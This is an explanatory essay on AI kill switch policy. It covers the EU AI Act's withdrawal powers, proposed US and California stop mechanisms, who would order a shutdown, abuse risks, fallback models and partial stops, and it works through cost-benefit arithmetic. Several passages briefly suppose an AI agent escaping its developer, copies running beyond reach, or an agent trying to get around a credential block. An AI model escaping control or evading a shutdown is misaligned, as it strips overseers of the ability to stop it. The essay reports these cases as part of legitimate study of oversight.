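Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, ask the provider to reduce the risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. If a quarter of that revenue came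 from Europe, the fine would equal about 44 days of European revenue, so refusing a short withdrawal could cost more than accepting it. The power is too new for anyone to know how readily the Commission will use it, and it covers only the European market.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

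| Power | Who decides | What would justify a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | In committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | US commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Not passed; revised text still awaited on 26 November |
| California's proposal | State officials, if the developer does not act | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control | Recommendation only |
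| EU AI Act | European Commission | A stop is necessary and appropriate | Enforceable since 2 August |

### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier asked in Lawfare who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when. The bills contain partial answers, but these conflict.

If Congress and California passed all three proposals, two federal secretaries and a state could each claim power over the same model. That would make both justified stops and false alarms more likely, unless each official waited for another to act.

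What to stop depends on the incident. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a company can block the address or account of a criminal who uses a commercial model, whereas an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. An order to the developer will not stop copies running on someone else's machines, and disabling those copies would be difficult, according to California's report.

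The bills differ most on when a stop is justified. Waiting for an incident gives courts something definite to examine but may mean stopping too late. Acting on a forecast could prevent the first disaster but leaves more room for error and political abuse.

A president with a general power to shut down AI systems could abuse it by threatening to take a company's products away from all its customers. This is a realistic worry, given that Trump's February order against Claude followed a quarrel with Anthropic. Competitors might also lobby for an order against a rival, since they would gain its users.

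Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also fears that companies would aim only for the government's minimum standard instead of competing to be safer.

Supporters can reply that the government already has much of this power, with fewer limits, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has no coherent legal standard for using this power. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to explain each order to Congress and let the company challenge it in court. Those protections would limit abuse only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls instead, which the bill would not do.

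Supporters also argue that current law does not guarantee that developers can stop their systems. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, calls this a gap. Requiring developers to keep a working switch carries less political risk than letting officials order its use, because the requirement does not let officials single out a company they dislike. Congress could pass the requirement alone, but developers would then still decide whether to stop their systems.

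An official with the power to order a stop may also choose not to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act allows the secretary to order a stop but doesn't require it. The homeland security and commerce secretaries both serve under Trump, who has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Public opinion could push officials toward a stop. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. But few of those people would have been thinking about losing a service they depended on.

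Lawmakers could require an official who receives a serious incident report either to order a stop or to explain publicly, within a day or two, why they haven't. The official could then no longer avoid blame by saying nothing.

### Making a stop cheaper

Drills and other preparation can also lower C, which makes everyone with access to the switch more willing to use it. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off some of its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build a service that can cope with losing them. An AI developer could regularly withdraw a model from a small group of consenting customers to find out which of their systems fail without it. The independent tests proposed in California would mainly check whether the switch works, but they could also measure how much damage a shutdown does.

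Fallback systems reduce the damage from a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security department would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion and prevent a $10 trillion harm. It is then worth its cost if the chance of that harm is above 0.1%. A backup that can do four fifths of the work cuts the cost to $2 billion and the threshold to 0.02%. The backup helps less if it shares the fault. If the older version carries a tenth of the danger, switching to it removes only 90% of the risk and the threshold is about 0.022%, and if it is just as dangerous, switching removes none of the risk.

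Customers have their own reasons to prepare for losing a model. The June order cut British companies off from Anthropic's newest models without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out. Some businesses now ask for kill switches in their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget. O'Brien and colleagues also advised developers to state in contracts that they might restrict or withdraw a model. A customer who has agreed to this has more reason to keep a substitute and less reason to sue if the developer acts on it.

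Developers can also limit how much a stop shuts down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company Salesforce that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. The product blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs to work. Salesforce claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to get around it.

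A developer has to build the means for a partial stop before it needs one. If Anthropic had already been checking its users' nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans.

Partial stops can make a full shutdown less likely, though. Suppose 5% of a system's uses carry 60% of its risk. Blocking those uses costs $0.5 billion instead of $10 billion, and is worthwhile once the chance of a $10 trillion disaster exceeds about 0.008%. Shutting down the rest would cost another $9.5 billion but remove only the remaining 40% of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the original chance of disaster was above about 0.24%. That is more than twice the 0.1% at which the owner would have shut down the whole system if a partial stop had not been an option. If the original chance was 0.2%, the owner would block the riskiest uses and keep the rest running, leaving a 0.08% chance of disaster.
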